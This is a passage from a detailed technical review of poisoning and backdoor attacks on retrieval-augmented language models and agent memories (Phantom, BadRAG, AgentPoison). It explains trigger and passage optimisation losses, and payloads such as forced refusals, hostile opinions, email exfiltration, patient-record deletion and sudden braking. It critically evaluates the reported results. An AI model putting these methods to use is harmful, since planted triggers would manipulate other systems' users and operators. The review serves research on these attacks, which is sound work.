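| Hostile opinion | Xbox | 10.7% | 0 → 88.0% | 0 → 85.3% | 0 → 88.0% | 0 → 84.0% |

The Gemma refusal rates overstate the attack's effect, because both models already refused about half of the questions without it. With the trigger "Spotify", the attack raised Gemma-7B's refusal rate by only nine points. With "iPhone", Gemma-2B refused 93.3% of questions, but the planted passage was retrieved for only 90.7%, so it can't have caused all of the refusals. Llama3-8B's refusal rate is a better measure of the effect because that model rarely refused without the attack.

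The hostile opinions start from a baseline of zero, which makes them stronger evidence that the attack works, but the harm varies a lot. Chaudhari and colleagues sort the outputs into three kinds, all of which contain the hostile opening. Some go on to insult the company or person, some add nothing useful, and some answer the question properly. Llama3-8B tended to answer properly, so a user would see that something was wrong but still get the information.

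With so few queries, the figures are also rough. Changing k from five to three or ten lowered the success rate with Gemma-2B by 12 to 21 points for "LeBron James" and "Xbox", but hardly affected it for "Amazon". No obvious mechanism would favour exactly five passages, so chance probably explains part of this. The retrieval results held up better. When Chaudhari and colleagues used 75 queries instead of 25, the search missed the passage for 5.6% to 12.0% of them, depending on the trigger.

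More harmful outputs were harder to get. The command alone did not make any of the models threaten or insult the user. With a generator string of 128 tokens and 128 rounds of optimization, Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of cases and Llama3-8B issued death threats in 28%, according to the researchers' own reading of the outputs. Llama3-8B misused a tool much more often. When given access to an email function, it sent the retrieved passages in 54.7% of cases with the command alone and in 64.0% with the generator string.

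An attacker who doesn't know the victim's language model can still plant a passage optimized for a different model. Passages optimized for Vicuna-7B produced hostile opinions from Gemma-7B in 28% to 63% of cases, compared with about 83% for passages optimized for Gemma-7B. For OpenAI's models, Chaudhari and colleagues used only the plain command to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of the triggered questions, and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. The researchers give no refusal rates without the attack, so its effect on these models is unclear. They also demonstrated Phantom on Chat with RTX, an Nvidia product whose embedder they didn't know.

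Phantom's tables cover only queries that contain the trigger. They don't show how often other queries retrieved the planted passage, although the loss penalizes such retrievals. BadRAG provides better evidence on this.

### BadRAG's objective and its merged passages

BadRAG's attacker has white-box access to the embedder but knows nothing about the language model. The attack differs from Phantom mainly in the scope of its trigger. People can ask about the US Republican party without using its name, so BadRAG collects frequent terms on the topic, such as politicians' names and political slogans, from news outlets or Wikipedia. Any of these terms in a query should set off the attack.

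They begin with a single keyword τ. As in Phantom, they compare queries with and without it, but they combine the similarities in a contrastive loss like the one used to train embedders:

L = −mean over q of log [ exp(s(q + τ, p)) / ( exp(s(q + τ, p)) + Σᵢ exp(s(qᵢ, p)) ) ]

Here s is the dot product of the two embeddings, and the sum runs over queries without the keyword. The loss approaches zero when the planted passage is much more similar to the triggered query than to any query without the keyword. The optimization changes only the passage, whereas TrojanRAG used such a loss to change the embedder.

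Because of its exponentials, the contrastive loss gives more weight to ordinary queries that are more similar to the passage, while Phantom's loss weights them all equally. If the triggered query has a similarity of 5 to the passage and three ordinary queries have similarities of 1, 1 and 4, Phantom's loss would push all three down equally. In the contrastive loss, the query at 4 counts about 20 times as much as either of the others, because exp(4) is about 20 times exp(1). The optimization therefore concentrates on the ordinary queries most likely to retrieve the passage by mistake. Once the triggered query is well ahead of all of them, widening the gap barely lowers the contrastive loss, but it continues to lower Phantom's.

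A topic with dozens of keywords poses a further problem. A separate passage for each keyword would work, but it would take many passages, and a single passage can't easily match keywords that move queries in different directions. BadRAG's solution has three steps:

1. Optimize one passage for each keyword.
2. Group the passages whose embeddings lie close together, using the k-means clustering algorithm.
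3. Take the passage at the centre of each group and optimize it again, this time for all the keywords in that group.

In the last step, BadRAG replaces the similarity term for the single keyword with an average over the group. It averages after taking the exponential, so the keyword that already fits best dominates, and a passage could score well while matching the others poorly. Grouping limits this risk because the keywords in a group affect the passage in similar ways.

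With ten passages, the merged version succeeded for 98.2% of triggered queries and the plain version for 29.6%. Even 200 plain passages reached only 71.5% (the text of the paper gives 71.8%). BadRAG attributes the gap to the difficulty of making one passage similar to a range of keywords at once. After merging, each passage has to cover only a few related keywords.

BadRAG reports that ten poisoned passages make up 0.04% of the store. This matches SQuAD, its smallest question-answering store, which has about 23,000 passages. Ten passages would be about 0.0004% of Natural Questions, which has 2.6 million.

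### A headline figure from one embedder

BadRAG's best-known result is that 98.9% of triggered queries retrieved a planted passage in first place, against 0.15% of clean ones. Both numbers are averages over three datasets for a single embedder, Contriever. The developers also attacked the Dense Passage Retriever and ANCE, an embedder trained on MS MARCO, with passages that they optimized for each. The results were far weaker:

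| Embedder | Natural Questions, first place | MS MARCO, first place | SQuAD, first place | Top ten, all datasets | Clean queries, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.1–100% | 0.12–0.54% |
| Dense Passage Retriever | 13.9% | 22.8% | 21.6% | 16.9–42.9% | 0.11–0.29% |
| ANCE | 61.6% | 16.3% | 63.9% | 29.6–81.5% | 0.09–0.35% |

With every embedder, fewer than 2% of clean queries retrieved a planted passage, even among the top 50 results. However, the merged passages worked reliably only with Contriever in this test.

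Contriever, the only one of the three trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, was also the easiest target for Zhong and colleagues' corpus poisoning. In the table, the Dense Passage Retriever, trained here on Natural Questions, resisted best on that dataset, and ANCE resisted best on MS MARCO. An embedder places the right passages especially close to questions like those it was trained on, so a planted passage is probably harder to rank above them.

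Phantom has the same weakness. With a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, the search missed the planted passage for 48% of "Xbox" queries, 40% of "Netflix" queries and 6.7% of "LeBron James" queries. With the Dense Passage Retriever, it missed the passage for 29% to 62% of queries, even though Chaudhari and colleagues doubled the retrieval string to 256 tokens.

The two attacks were also tested on different kinds of queries. Phantom used questions in which the trigger occurred naturally. BadRAG inserted a keyword at a random place in existing questions, so a question about chemistry might contain the name of a politician. Few genuine passages match such a question well, which presumably makes it easier for a planted one to rank first. A question that was really about the politician would match many genuine passages.

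### BadRAG's payloads on GPT-4 and Claude 3

BadRAG has two kinds of payload, and neither needs access to the language model. The first makes the model refuse to answer by planting a statement that the retrieved texts contain private information, which the model's safety training has taught it to protect. With ten planted passages, GPT-4 refused 72% to 75% of triggered questions and Claude 3 Opus refused 98% to 99.8%. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. A direct instruction to ignore the retrieved texts made GPT-4 refuse only 2.4% of the time.

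BadRAG suggests that Claude 3 refused more often because its safety training was more thorough. This is a guess, since only three models were tested, and one of them, the much smaller LLaMA-2, refused 83% to 87% of the time. In Phantom's tests, GPT-4 was less likely than GPT-3.5 to obey a plain command to refuse, which Chaudhari and colleagues also attribute to safety training. The same training might well protect a model against Phantom's payload and expose it to BadRAG's.

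BadRAG reports refusal rates below 0.3% for normal operation, but these come from queries without a keyword. It should also have measured how often the model refuses a question with a random keyword in it when the store is clean. However, GPT-4 refused only 2.4% of the time in the test with the failed instruction, so the keywords by themselves can't have caused many of its refusals.

The second payload steers the tone of an answer. Here the planted text is a genuine news article, chosen because it is favourable or unfavourable to the topic. Negative passages that the developers wrote for the purpose had little effect on GPT-4, with 4.2% of its answers coming out negative. With real articles, ChatGPT rated the following shares of answers as negative:

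| Topic | GPT-4, clean store | GPT-4, poisoned | Claude 3 Opus, clean store | Claude 3 Opus, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.2% | 72.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% |
| TikTok | 3.0% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 76.1% |
| Chinese people and topics | 0.0% | 29.7% | 0.0% | 17.2% |

For these tests the developers had ChatGPT write 300 open questions on each topic, which are closer to real use than questions with a stray keyword. Answer quality dropped by less than one point on a scale of one to ten. Models in RAG systems are supposed to summarize the reports they retrieve, so it would be difficult to train them not to summarize reports that are true but one-sided. The passage still has a garbled retrieval string in front of the article. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, a 2025 paper on detecting planted documents, describes a later method, AdvDecoding, that addresses this weakness by having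 a language model propose the tokens and favouring those that read naturally.

These results are from 2024, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and Claude 3. The retrieval side of the attack doesn't depend on the language model, and later researchers had trouble reproducing that part.

### A re-test with cosine similarity

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran both attacks under the same conditions, with Contriever, five retrieved texts and GPT-4o-mini. The attacker wanted the model to say it didn't know the answer. The researchers used 100 triggered questions per dataset and first removed those the model already declined to answer.

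Zhang and colleagues used cosine similarity by default. With it, Phantom never succeeded on any of five datasets, while BadRAG succeeded on 35% of questions from Natural Questions, 30% from HotpotQA, 6% from MS MARCO and none from the other two. When they switched to the dot product on the first three datasets, BadRAG's success rate rose to between 72% and 81%, and Phantom's rose to 97% on all three.

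They attribute the difference to the length of the embeddings, which affects only the dot product. The two-dimensional example from the introduction shows how this can happen. There, an ordinary word moved a query from 10 to 35 degrees, and a passage planted at 40 degrees was easy to retrieve. But the passage's similarity to the triggered query was only 0.13 higher than its similarity to the normal query, and Phantom's loss is designed to make this gap as large as possible.

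At 112.5 degrees, the direction in which the trigger shifts the query, the passage has a similarity of 0.22 to the triggered query and −0.22 to the normal one. The difference of 0.43 is the largest possible for a passage of length one, so minimizing the loss favors this direction. But the triggered query has a similarity of 0.64 to its third-best clean record, so a passage at 0.22 won't enter the top three. Under the dot product, a longer embedding solves the problem. With a length of four, the passage scores 0.87 for the triggered query, which puts it in second place, and −0.87 for the normal one. Cosine similarity divides by the length, which brings the score back to 0.22.

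Neither attack's loss accounts for the other records in the store, so an attacker can optimize a passage without seeing them, but the passage can achieve a low loss and still rank below genuine ones. BadRAG, which uses the dot product throughout, argues that its passages do not need unusually long embeddings. The re-test makes it doubtful that this holds in general.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding relevant texts to the store. With five more correct texts for each question, BadRAG succeeded at most 1% of the time and Phantom never did, and on Natural Questions the dot product no longer helped either attack. These results overstate how much protection relevant texts provide, because few real stores contain texts like the ones added. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues put a copy of the question at the start of each, which is also how PoisonedRAG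 gets its passages retrieved. Five such texts can fill all five places in the retrieved results.

Their results also show that refusals are an unreliable measure of an attack's success. When they replaced Contriever with ANCE, both attacks appeared to succeed on 35% of questions from Natural Questions, although the search retrieved almost none of the planted passages. The model must have refused for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues had noticed while selecting their questions that adding a trigger often made the model say "I don't know" without any attack.

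Whether a brand name works as a trigger thus depends on the embedder, the similarity measure and the competing records, none of which the attacker controls. In the same benchmark, AgentPoison, which optimizes the trigger instead of using a given word, succeeded on 99% of questions from Natural Questions with either similarity measure.

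## AgentPoison: optimizing the trigger itself

*AGENTPOISON*, published by Chen, Xiang and colleagues in July 2024, optimizes the trigger, which Phantom and BadRAG take as given. The trigger can be any short string, and the method searches for one that moves queries to a region of the embedding space that suits the attack. It also attacks a different target, an agent whose memory supplies worked examples for the prompt. The language model infers from these examples how to handle the new query, a process called in-context learning.

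Someone who controls the examples in a model's prompt can make it misbehave without changing its weights. BadChain, an earlier attack, put a trigger in the question of some examples and a hostile result in their answers. The model then gave the same kind of result when a new question contained the trigger. BadChain assumes the poisoned examples are already in the prompt. In an agent with a memory, they get there only if the search retrieves them, and it may not do so if the trigger was chosen without regard to the embedder.

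In AgentPoison, each planted key is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted, so a trigger that clusters triggered queries in embedding space also places the planted keys in that cluster. The attacker therefore needs to optimize only the trigger's few tokens, not a separate passage for retrieval.

### What the attacker needs

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a small number of records to the store and compute gradients of the embedder. They suggest that an attacker could get write access if a third party hosts the agent's memory, or if the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A dishonest host would be in a much stronger position than a Wikipedia editor, because it could also read the whole store and would probably know the embedder.

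AgentPoison's optimization uses the embeddings of the store's clean keys, which Phantom and BadRAG don't need. An attacker who can't read the store would have to use similar data instead, which is sometimes easy to find. For instance, the driving agent in the paper uses a published set of 23,000 past experiences. The attacker also needs a sample of typical queries and, for one of the four losses, access to the victim's language model or a substitute for it.

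The trigger must then get into a query. An attacker with an account can type it, which is enough if the agent acts on something other people depend on, such as a hospital database. Getting it into another user's query is harder. The paper's overview shows a passenger giving a car an instruction that includes the trigger, but in the detailed example, the query describes the car's speed and surroundings, and the trigger follows the list of detected objects. Somebody would have to tamper with that text, and the threat model doesn't cover how.

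Dong and colleagues, who include AgentPoison co-author Zhen Xiang, criticize both assumptions. They argue that an attacker can often only send queries and read the replies. Their attack makes the agent write the misleading records itself, and the only trigger it needs in another user's query is a term that user already uses, such as a patient number. But it assumes that all users share one memory. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes another attack carried out through normal use of an agent, and also treats AgentPoison's direct write access as the stronger assumption.

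### Uniqueness and compactness

Gradients can't directly optimize the attacker's two goals, the wanted action for triggered queries and normal behaviour for the rest. A record is either in the top k or not, and most small changes to the trigger make no difference to that. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the goals with a problem about distances:

minimize over x: L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x)

subject to: L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

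Here x is the trigger. The uniqueness loss L_uni and the compactness loss L_cpt concern retrieval, and λ weights compactness relative to uniqueness. The target loss L_tar measures whether the language model produces the attacker's target action, and the coherence loss L_coh measures how natural the triggered query looks. The two constants η are upper limits on L_tar and L_coh.

To compute the uniqueness loss, the attacker first groups the embeddings of the clean keys with k-means clustering, which gives N cluster centres c₁ to c_N. The loss is the average distance between triggered queries and these centres, with a minus sign so that a greater distance means a lower loss:

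L_uni(x) = −(1 / (N·|Q|)) Σₙ Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ x) − cₙ‖

Q is the set of sample queries, |Q| is their number, and qⱼ is one of them. The expression qⱼ ⊕ x is qⱼ with the trigger x inserted, E is the embedder, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance.

The compactness loss is the average distance between the triggered queries and their own mean:

L_cpt(x) = (1/|Q|) Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖

where Ē(x) is the mean embedding of all the sample queries with the trigger inserted.

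A small example shows why the attacker needs both. Suppose that embeddings have two entries, that the search uses straight-line distance, and that the clean records sit in two tight groups at (0, 0) and (6, 0). The attacker has two sample queries and compares three triggers, with λ = 1:

| Trigger | Query 1 moves to | Query 2 moves to | L_uni | L_cpt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 6) | (3, −6) | −6.71 | 6.00 | −0.71 |
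| B | (3, 4) | (3, 5) | −5.42 | 0.50 | −4.92 |
| C | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | −3.08 | 0.50 | −2.58 |

For trigger B, query 1 is 5 units from each centre and query 2 is 5.83 units from each, so the average distance is 5.42. The mean of the two query points is (3, 4.5), and each point is half a unit from it. B has the lowest sum, so it is selected.

The attacker now plants one record, whose key is query 1 with the trigger. Under B, triggered query 2 is 1 unit from the planted key and 5.83 from the nearest clean record, so the retriever returns the planted record. A normal query at (2, 0) is 2 units from a clean record and 4.12 from the planted key, so the retriever returns the clean one.

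Trigger A has the best uniqueness loss of the three but moves the two queries in opposite directions. Triggered query 2 is 12 units from the planted key and 6.71 from the clean records, so the attack fails. Trigger C clusters the queries as tightly as B, and triggered query 2 retrieves the planted record. But the cluster lies between the two groups of clean records, where normal queries also fall. The normal query at (2, 0) is 1 unit from the planted key and also retrieves the planted record.

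Which trigger wins also depends on the weight λ. If λ were 0.2 instead of 1, trigger A would beat B, with a score of −5.51 against −5.32. Chen and colleagues list their search settings but give no value for λ.

Suppose every triggered query lies within a distance r of the cluster's center. The planted keys are themselves triggered queries, so by the triangle inequality, a new triggered query is at most 2r from any of them. It is also at least D − r from a clean record at distance D from the center. If D is greater than 3r for every clean record, all the planted keys therefore rank ahead of all the clean ones. Compactness reduces r and uniqueness increases D. Normal queries are safe because clean keys are old queries, so new ones tend to fall among them and far from the cluster.

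This also explains why AgentPoison needs so few records. In a tight cluster, one planted key is close to every triggered query, and k planted keys can fill all k places. The corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues can need hundreds of passages because it has to cover ordinary queries wherever they lie. Later attacks keep the same two aims. MemPoison, by Wang and colleagues, adds a condition on the wording of the trigger, and *MemVenom* applies the aims to screenshot embeddings.

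### Where the losses and the search can disagree

The guarantee depends on the most distant triggered query and the nearest clean record, but both losses are averages, so a bad trigger could still score well. Suppose the store in the example also had a small group of clean records at (3, 20). A trigger that sent every query to that point would have an average distance of 13.48 from the three centres, compared with 8.78 for B, and a compactness loss of zero. It would easily outscore B even though its queries would land on top of clean records. Using the distance to the nearest centre instead of the average would avoid this mistake.

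The losses also measure distance differently from the search, which ranks keys by cosine similarity. If all embeddings have length one, the two measures give the same ranking, because

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

If embedding lengths vary, a trigger can reduce the uniqueness loss just by making the embeddings longer, which doesn't help when retrieval uses cosine similarity. AgentPoison's results in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between the loss and the retrieval metric did little to weaken the attack there.

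The paper's definition of retrieval mistakenly describes the K most relevant keys as those with the *minimum* cosine similarity to the query. The definition should use the maximum. With the minimum, the system would return the least relevant records in the store, and moving triggered queries close to the planted keys would prevent the attack from working. The error appears in both the July 2024 preprint and the published NeurIPS version.

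### The target and coherence losses

Chen and colleagues suggest that the unusual embedding of a triggered query also helps to make the language model follow the planted records, because the query is distinct in meaning and so easier to associate with a harmful action. This is doubtful, since the language model reads the text and never receives the embedder's output. The target loss addresses the question directly:

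L_tar(x) = −(1/|Q|) Σⱼ p(a | qⱼ ⊕ x, R(qⱼ ⊕ x))

Here a is the action the attacker wants, R(qⱼ ⊕ x) is the set of records the poisoned store returns for the triggered query, and p is the language model's probability of choosing that action given the triggered query and those records. The loss is −1 if the model is certain to choose the action and 0 if it never does. Changing the trigger changes the planted keys, so the attacker must rebuild those keys, repeat the retrieval and run the language model again for each candidate trigger.

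The attacker wants the driving agent to stop suddenly. For the medical-records agent, the goal is a reasoning step that calls for deleting a patient's data, which should lead the agent to include a deletion command in the code it writes. The question-answering agent is meant to state in its reasoning that the question contains the trigger, then give a wrong or useless answer.

The coherence loss is the average improbability of the tokens in the triggered query, according to a small language model:

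L_coh(x) = −(1/T) Σᵢ log p_s(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, wᵢ is the i-th token, and p_s is the probability that the small model assigns to wᵢ given the preceding tokens. Chen and colleagues use GPT-2 as the small model. The exponential of the loss is the query's perplexity, so keeping the loss low also helps the query pass a perplexity filter.

The average covers the whole query, not just the trigger, because the trigger may appear anywhere in the text and should fit its surroundings. This makes the loss much stricter for short queries. Suppose that ordinary tokens contribute 2.5 each and the six tokens of a garbled trigger contribute 10 each. Adding the trigger raises the perplexity from about 12 to 14 in a query of 300 ordinary tokens, but from about 12 to 69 in a query of 20. A strange phrase can therefore be less noticeable in a driving agent's long description of the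 road than in a one-line question.

### How the search proceeds

Chen and colleagues ask a language model to write the starting trigger, a short string that is relevant to the agent's task and doesn't change the right answer to an example query. The number of tokens stays fixed during the search. In the main experiments, the trigger has six tokens for the driving agent, five for question answering and two for medical records.

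In each round, the program picks a random position in the trigger and looks for a better token. It ranks the whole vocabulary by HotFlip's estimate of L_uni + λ · L_cpt and keeps the 500 tokens with the lowest values. The paper treats the other two losses as constraints instead of adding them to the objective, so that only the embedder has to supply gradients.

The program next draws 100 of the 500 tokens at random, favouring those that make the query more fluent. This step replaces the limit η_coh, because Chen and colleagues found that a sensible limit varies too much with the data to set in advance. Fluency is therefore only a preference, and the program can still produce a garbled trigger. The finished trigger for the driving agent reads almost like an instruction to a driver, but the one for question answering is a string of names and other words with no evident connection, and the one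 for medical records has nothing to do with medicine.

The program then checks the remaining tokens against the target constraint. Early in the search, hardly any trigger makes the model choose the target action often enough, so a strict limit would reject nearly everything. The program instead accepts a token if the target loss is below η_tar or no higher than in the previous round. Among the tokens that pass, it keeps those that most improve the retrieval objective and starts the next round with the resulting triggers.

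The method is a beam search, which can carry several triggers from one round to the next, but Chen and colleagues' published settings use a beam size of 1. The program therefore follows a single trigger and accepts one improving swap after another. If a better trigger differs in two tokens and neither swap helps alone, the search can reach it only through other improving swaps. A different starting phrase might lead to a different result.

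The same settings list η_tar as 0.8, which can't be right as written, because the target loss is never above zero and every trigger would satisfy the limit. Chen and colleagues may have meant that the model should choose the target action with a probability of at least 0.8, which would make the limit −0.8. The paper doesn't make clear which value the program used, and this affects how much of the attack's success one can credit to the target loss.

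AgentPoison's optimization can run for up to 1,000 iterations, but the triggered queries separate from normal ones much sooner. In the paper's plots for the driving agent, the two are mixed together at the start, and by the fifteenth iteration the triggered queries form a separate, tighter cluster. This happens with all five embedders plotted.

### A false example and a truthful one

Once the attacker has the trigger, it remains to decide what the planted examples should teach. Chen and colleagues use two kinds.

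In what AgentPoison calls an adversarial backdoor, the attacker takes an ordinary example, inserts the trigger into its query and replaces the solution. For example, a medical record query that originally led to a harmless lookup now leads to a deletion. The model sees several such cases in its prompt and follows the pattern. These records are effective but easy to expose, because anyone who compares the query with the solution can see that the solution is wrong.

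The other kind, the spurious correlation, uses genuine examples in which the correct solution is already the action the attacker wants. The attacker adds only the trigger, so the examples contain no false answers. For a driving agent, these are situations in which the car was right to stop. In the paper's illustration, one retrieved example describes a stationary car with a bicycle nearby, and its plan is to stop. The new query describes a moving car but contains the same trigger, and the model again plans a stop.

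The model has learned to connect stopping with the trigger instead of the traffic. The driving agent's prompt makes this easier because it also contains a few standard examples without the trigger. If those recommend other manoeuvres, the trigger is the most obvious difference between the examples that end in a stop and the ones that don't. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes this as a general weakness. When a word in the examples happens to occur with one label, the model may predict the label from that word and pay less attention to the rest of the text.

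Each planted driving record contains a sensible decision and, at most, an odd phrase, so removing every record with a wrong answer would not stop the attack.

Chen and colleagues describe this strategy as novel, but Zhao, Jia and colleagues had used the same idea six months earlier in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024). They inserted a fixed sentence into some of the negative film reviews that served as examples in a prompt and left all the labels correct. A model given these examples then tended to classify any review containing the sentence as negative. The attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on average across three classification datasets with the OPT family of language models. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker writes the examples in the prompt, but AgentPoison adds a way to get such examples retrieved from a store full of others.

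Truthful examples suit only some goals, because the attacker has to find cases in which the harmful action was correct. Stopping is often correct for a car, but few, if any, correct answers to questions about hospital records involve deleting a patient's data, and no genuine solution would mention the attacker's trigger. This is probably why Chen and colleagues used truthful examples only for the driving agent and altered ones for the other two.

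### A theorem for black-box language models

The target loss requires the probability that the language model assigns to an action, and a provider may not reveal it. Chen and colleagues propose to run the model repeatedly and count how often it chooses the wanted action. They support this with a theorem on the number of runs, N, that the attacker needs:

N ≥ (64/ε²) · (2d · ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

With that many samples, the estimated loss is at most ε below the true loss with probability at least 1 − γ, so an attacker would rarely think a trigger works much better than it does. The number d is a VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible combination. It measures how flexible the family is.

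The paper concludes that the required number of runs grows only polynomially as ε shrinks. The formula supports this if d is fixed, but the proof gives little reason to think that d is small. It bounds d by one plus the dimension of a set of functions that describe the model's output probabilities, and assumes that this set is a finite-dimensional vector space. The set can't be a vector space, because a vector space contains every multiple of its members, and doubling a probability of 0.7 gives 1.4, which isn't a probability. A larger space could contain all these functions, but Chen and colleagues don't estimate its dimension. Even with d = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives about 640,000 runs.

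The proof also changes what the attacker is estimating. In the proof, a success is counted when the wanted action is more probable than the runner-up, as if the model always gave its most probable answer. If the wanted action has a probability of 0.6 for every query, the true target loss is −0.6, but the estimate would be −1 because such a model would choose that action every time. More runs wouldn't reduce this error. For an attacker who cares only about what the agent does, −1 is arguably more useful, but it isn't the quantity in the theorem.

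A much simpler argument supports the practical idea. If the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, each run on a randomly chosen query is like the toss of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives

N ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

for a single trigger that the attacker has fixed in advance. With the same ε and γ as before, 185 runs are enough, and no assumption about vector spaces is necessary. The cost comes from the number of triggers. Testing 100 candidates in a round would take 18,500 runs, and 1,000 rounds would take 18.5 million. An attacker who pays for each call would have to accept rougher estimates, test fewer candidates or run the search on an open language model and hope that the victim's model responds to the examples in the same way.

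## What the AgentPoison experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements, and EHRAgent writes code that queries hospital records. A ReAct agent answers multi-step yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset by alternating between reasoning and looking things up.

| Agent | Records in the store | Planted records | Poisoning rate | Trigger length | Test queries |
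|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | about 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 6 tokens | 250 |
| Question answering | about 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 5 tokens | 229 |
| Health records | about 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 2 tokens | 100 |

The AgentPoison abstract gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) repeats that figure. But the rate for the health agent was almost 0.3%.

The health agent also differed from the published EHRAgent, which starts with four stored examples. Almost every attack worked against a memory that small, so Chen and colleagues added 700 successful past cases to make the test harder. They also searched the memory with an embedder instead of edit distance.

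Chen and colleagues ran each agent with two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3, and two kinds of embedder, for 12 settings in all. The question-answering and health-records agents used the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) and REALM, an embedder trained jointly with a language model. For the driving agent, whose records consist largely of numbers, the researchers trained their own embedders of both kinds.

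Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with triggers from four older methods. GCG, which Phantom also adapted, searched only for a trigger that makes the language model choose the target action. AutoDAN writes readable jailbreak prompts, and they added retrieval to its goal because it did badly without that change. The other two were BadChain and the corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues. GCG and BadChain would be expected to do badly at retrieval because they don't optimize for it.

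### The headline averages

On average, the search returned only planted records for 81.2% of triggered queries. When it did, the agent chose the target action 59.4% of the time. Of all triggered queries, 62.6% ended in the harm the attacker wanted. The next table shows the paper's results for each method, averaged over the 12 settings.

| Method | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | Loss of benign accuracy (points) |
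|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 39% | 2.7 |
| BadChain | 27% | 42% | 3.9 |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 44% | 5.1 |
| Corpus poisoning | 58% | 49% | 6.0 |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 63% | 0.03 |

AgentPoison had the highest retrieval success in every setting and the highest end-to-end success in all but one. It also reduced accuracy on normal queries the least. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.74%, but their results give that figure only if the four settings where accuracy rose are counted as no change. If gains offset losses, the average loss is 0.03 points. The changes range from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.3. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved an agent, so much of this variation is probably chance.

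The abstract claims an average "attack success rate" above 80% on each agent. That fits the retrieval success rate, not the end-to-end rate. Retrieval success averaged 81% for driving, 98% for health records and 64% for question answering, so even by that measure the claim holds for only two of the three agents.

The 59.4% figure should cover only queries with successful retrieval, but it may not. With AutoDAN's trigger, LLaMA3 and REALM, the health agent had a retrieval success rate of 13.1% and a target-action rate of 1.6%. For 100 test questions, that would mean about 13 successful retrievals, and 1.6% of 13 is about a fifth of one question. Either Chen and colleagues pooled several runs or they did not restrict the count to successful retrievals.

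### Harm without retrieval

The end-to-end figure is harder to interpret than the retrieval figure. GCG filled the prompt with planted records for only 20% of queries but achieved its goal for 39%. Some of this gap could come from queries that retrieved a mix of planted and ordinary records. The paper counts these as retrieval failures, but the language model may still follow the planted records.

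For question answering, any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as end-to-end success, and partial retrieval can't explain the results. With LLaMA3 and REALM, every record retrieved with BadChain's trigger was planted for 1.2% of queries, and the agent never chose the target action in those cases. BadChain still had an end-to-end success rate of 45.1%. Without an attack, the agent answered only 51.0% of questions correctly, so 49.0% of its answers were already wrong or unhelpful.

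AgentPoison's own scores look different next to this error rate:

| Language model and embedder | Errors without an attack | AgentPoison, end to end | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DPR | 33.3% | 58.6% | 25.3 |
| GPT-3.5, REALM | 40.4% | 70.7% | 30.3 |
| LLaMA3, DPR | 52.5% | 72.3% | 19.8 |
| LLaMA3, REALM | 49.0% | 72.5% | 23.5 |

The attack therefore seems to add about 25 points, not the 69 suggested by its average score for this agent. This is a rough estimate, because AutoDAN scored 22.7% in the last of these settings, less than half the error rate without an attack. If every wrong answer counted toward the score, AutoDAN's trigger must have made the agent much more accurate. More likely, the scoring was narrower than the definition or varied between methods.

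The experiment needed one more condition, in which the agent receives the triggered queries but its store is clean. This would measure how often the attack appears to succeed because of the agent's ordinary mistakes or the trigger itself. Only success above that rate comes from the planted records. The trigger could have an effect of its own because a strange phrase can cause a model to make errors, and AutoDAN's triggers were plain instructions to do something harmful, which an agent might follow without retrieving anything.

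The driving agent's score has the same gap. An attack counts as successful if the planned path deviates from the correct one by more than a set amount over the next three seconds. This measures bad driving in general, so an attack can succeed without causing a collision. The best rival method was 3 to 9 points behind AgentPoison, depending on the driving setting. With 250 test queries, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

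The health agent's outcome is more specific to the attack, because an agent is unlikely to write a deletion command by accident. With LLaMA3 and REALM, 96.7% of triggered queries retrieved only planted records. The model produced the target reasoning step in 7.7% of cases, but the attack succeeded end to end in 68.9%. The model probably copied the command from the planted examples but not the reasoning. If so, the planted records caused the harm, and the 7.7% target-action rate understates their effect.

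Some later studies of memory poisoning include such a baseline, although they test other attacks. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) runs each case with and without the planted record and reports the difference. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent acts safely with an empty memory and then takes the attacker's action with a poisoned one. It does not compare its rates with AgentPoison's, partly because the two measure success differently. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark covering six language models, reports an error rate below 4% for each model with clean memory, so ordinary mistakes can't account for much of the attack success it measures.

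### What each loss contributes

Chen and colleagues also removed the four losses one at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastively trained embedder. Each pair of figures below gives retrieval success first, then end-to-end success.

| Version | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 80.0% / 56.8% | 65.5% / 58.6% | 98.9% / 58.3% |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4% / 51.0% | 25.5% / 42.0% | 65.6% / 37.7% |
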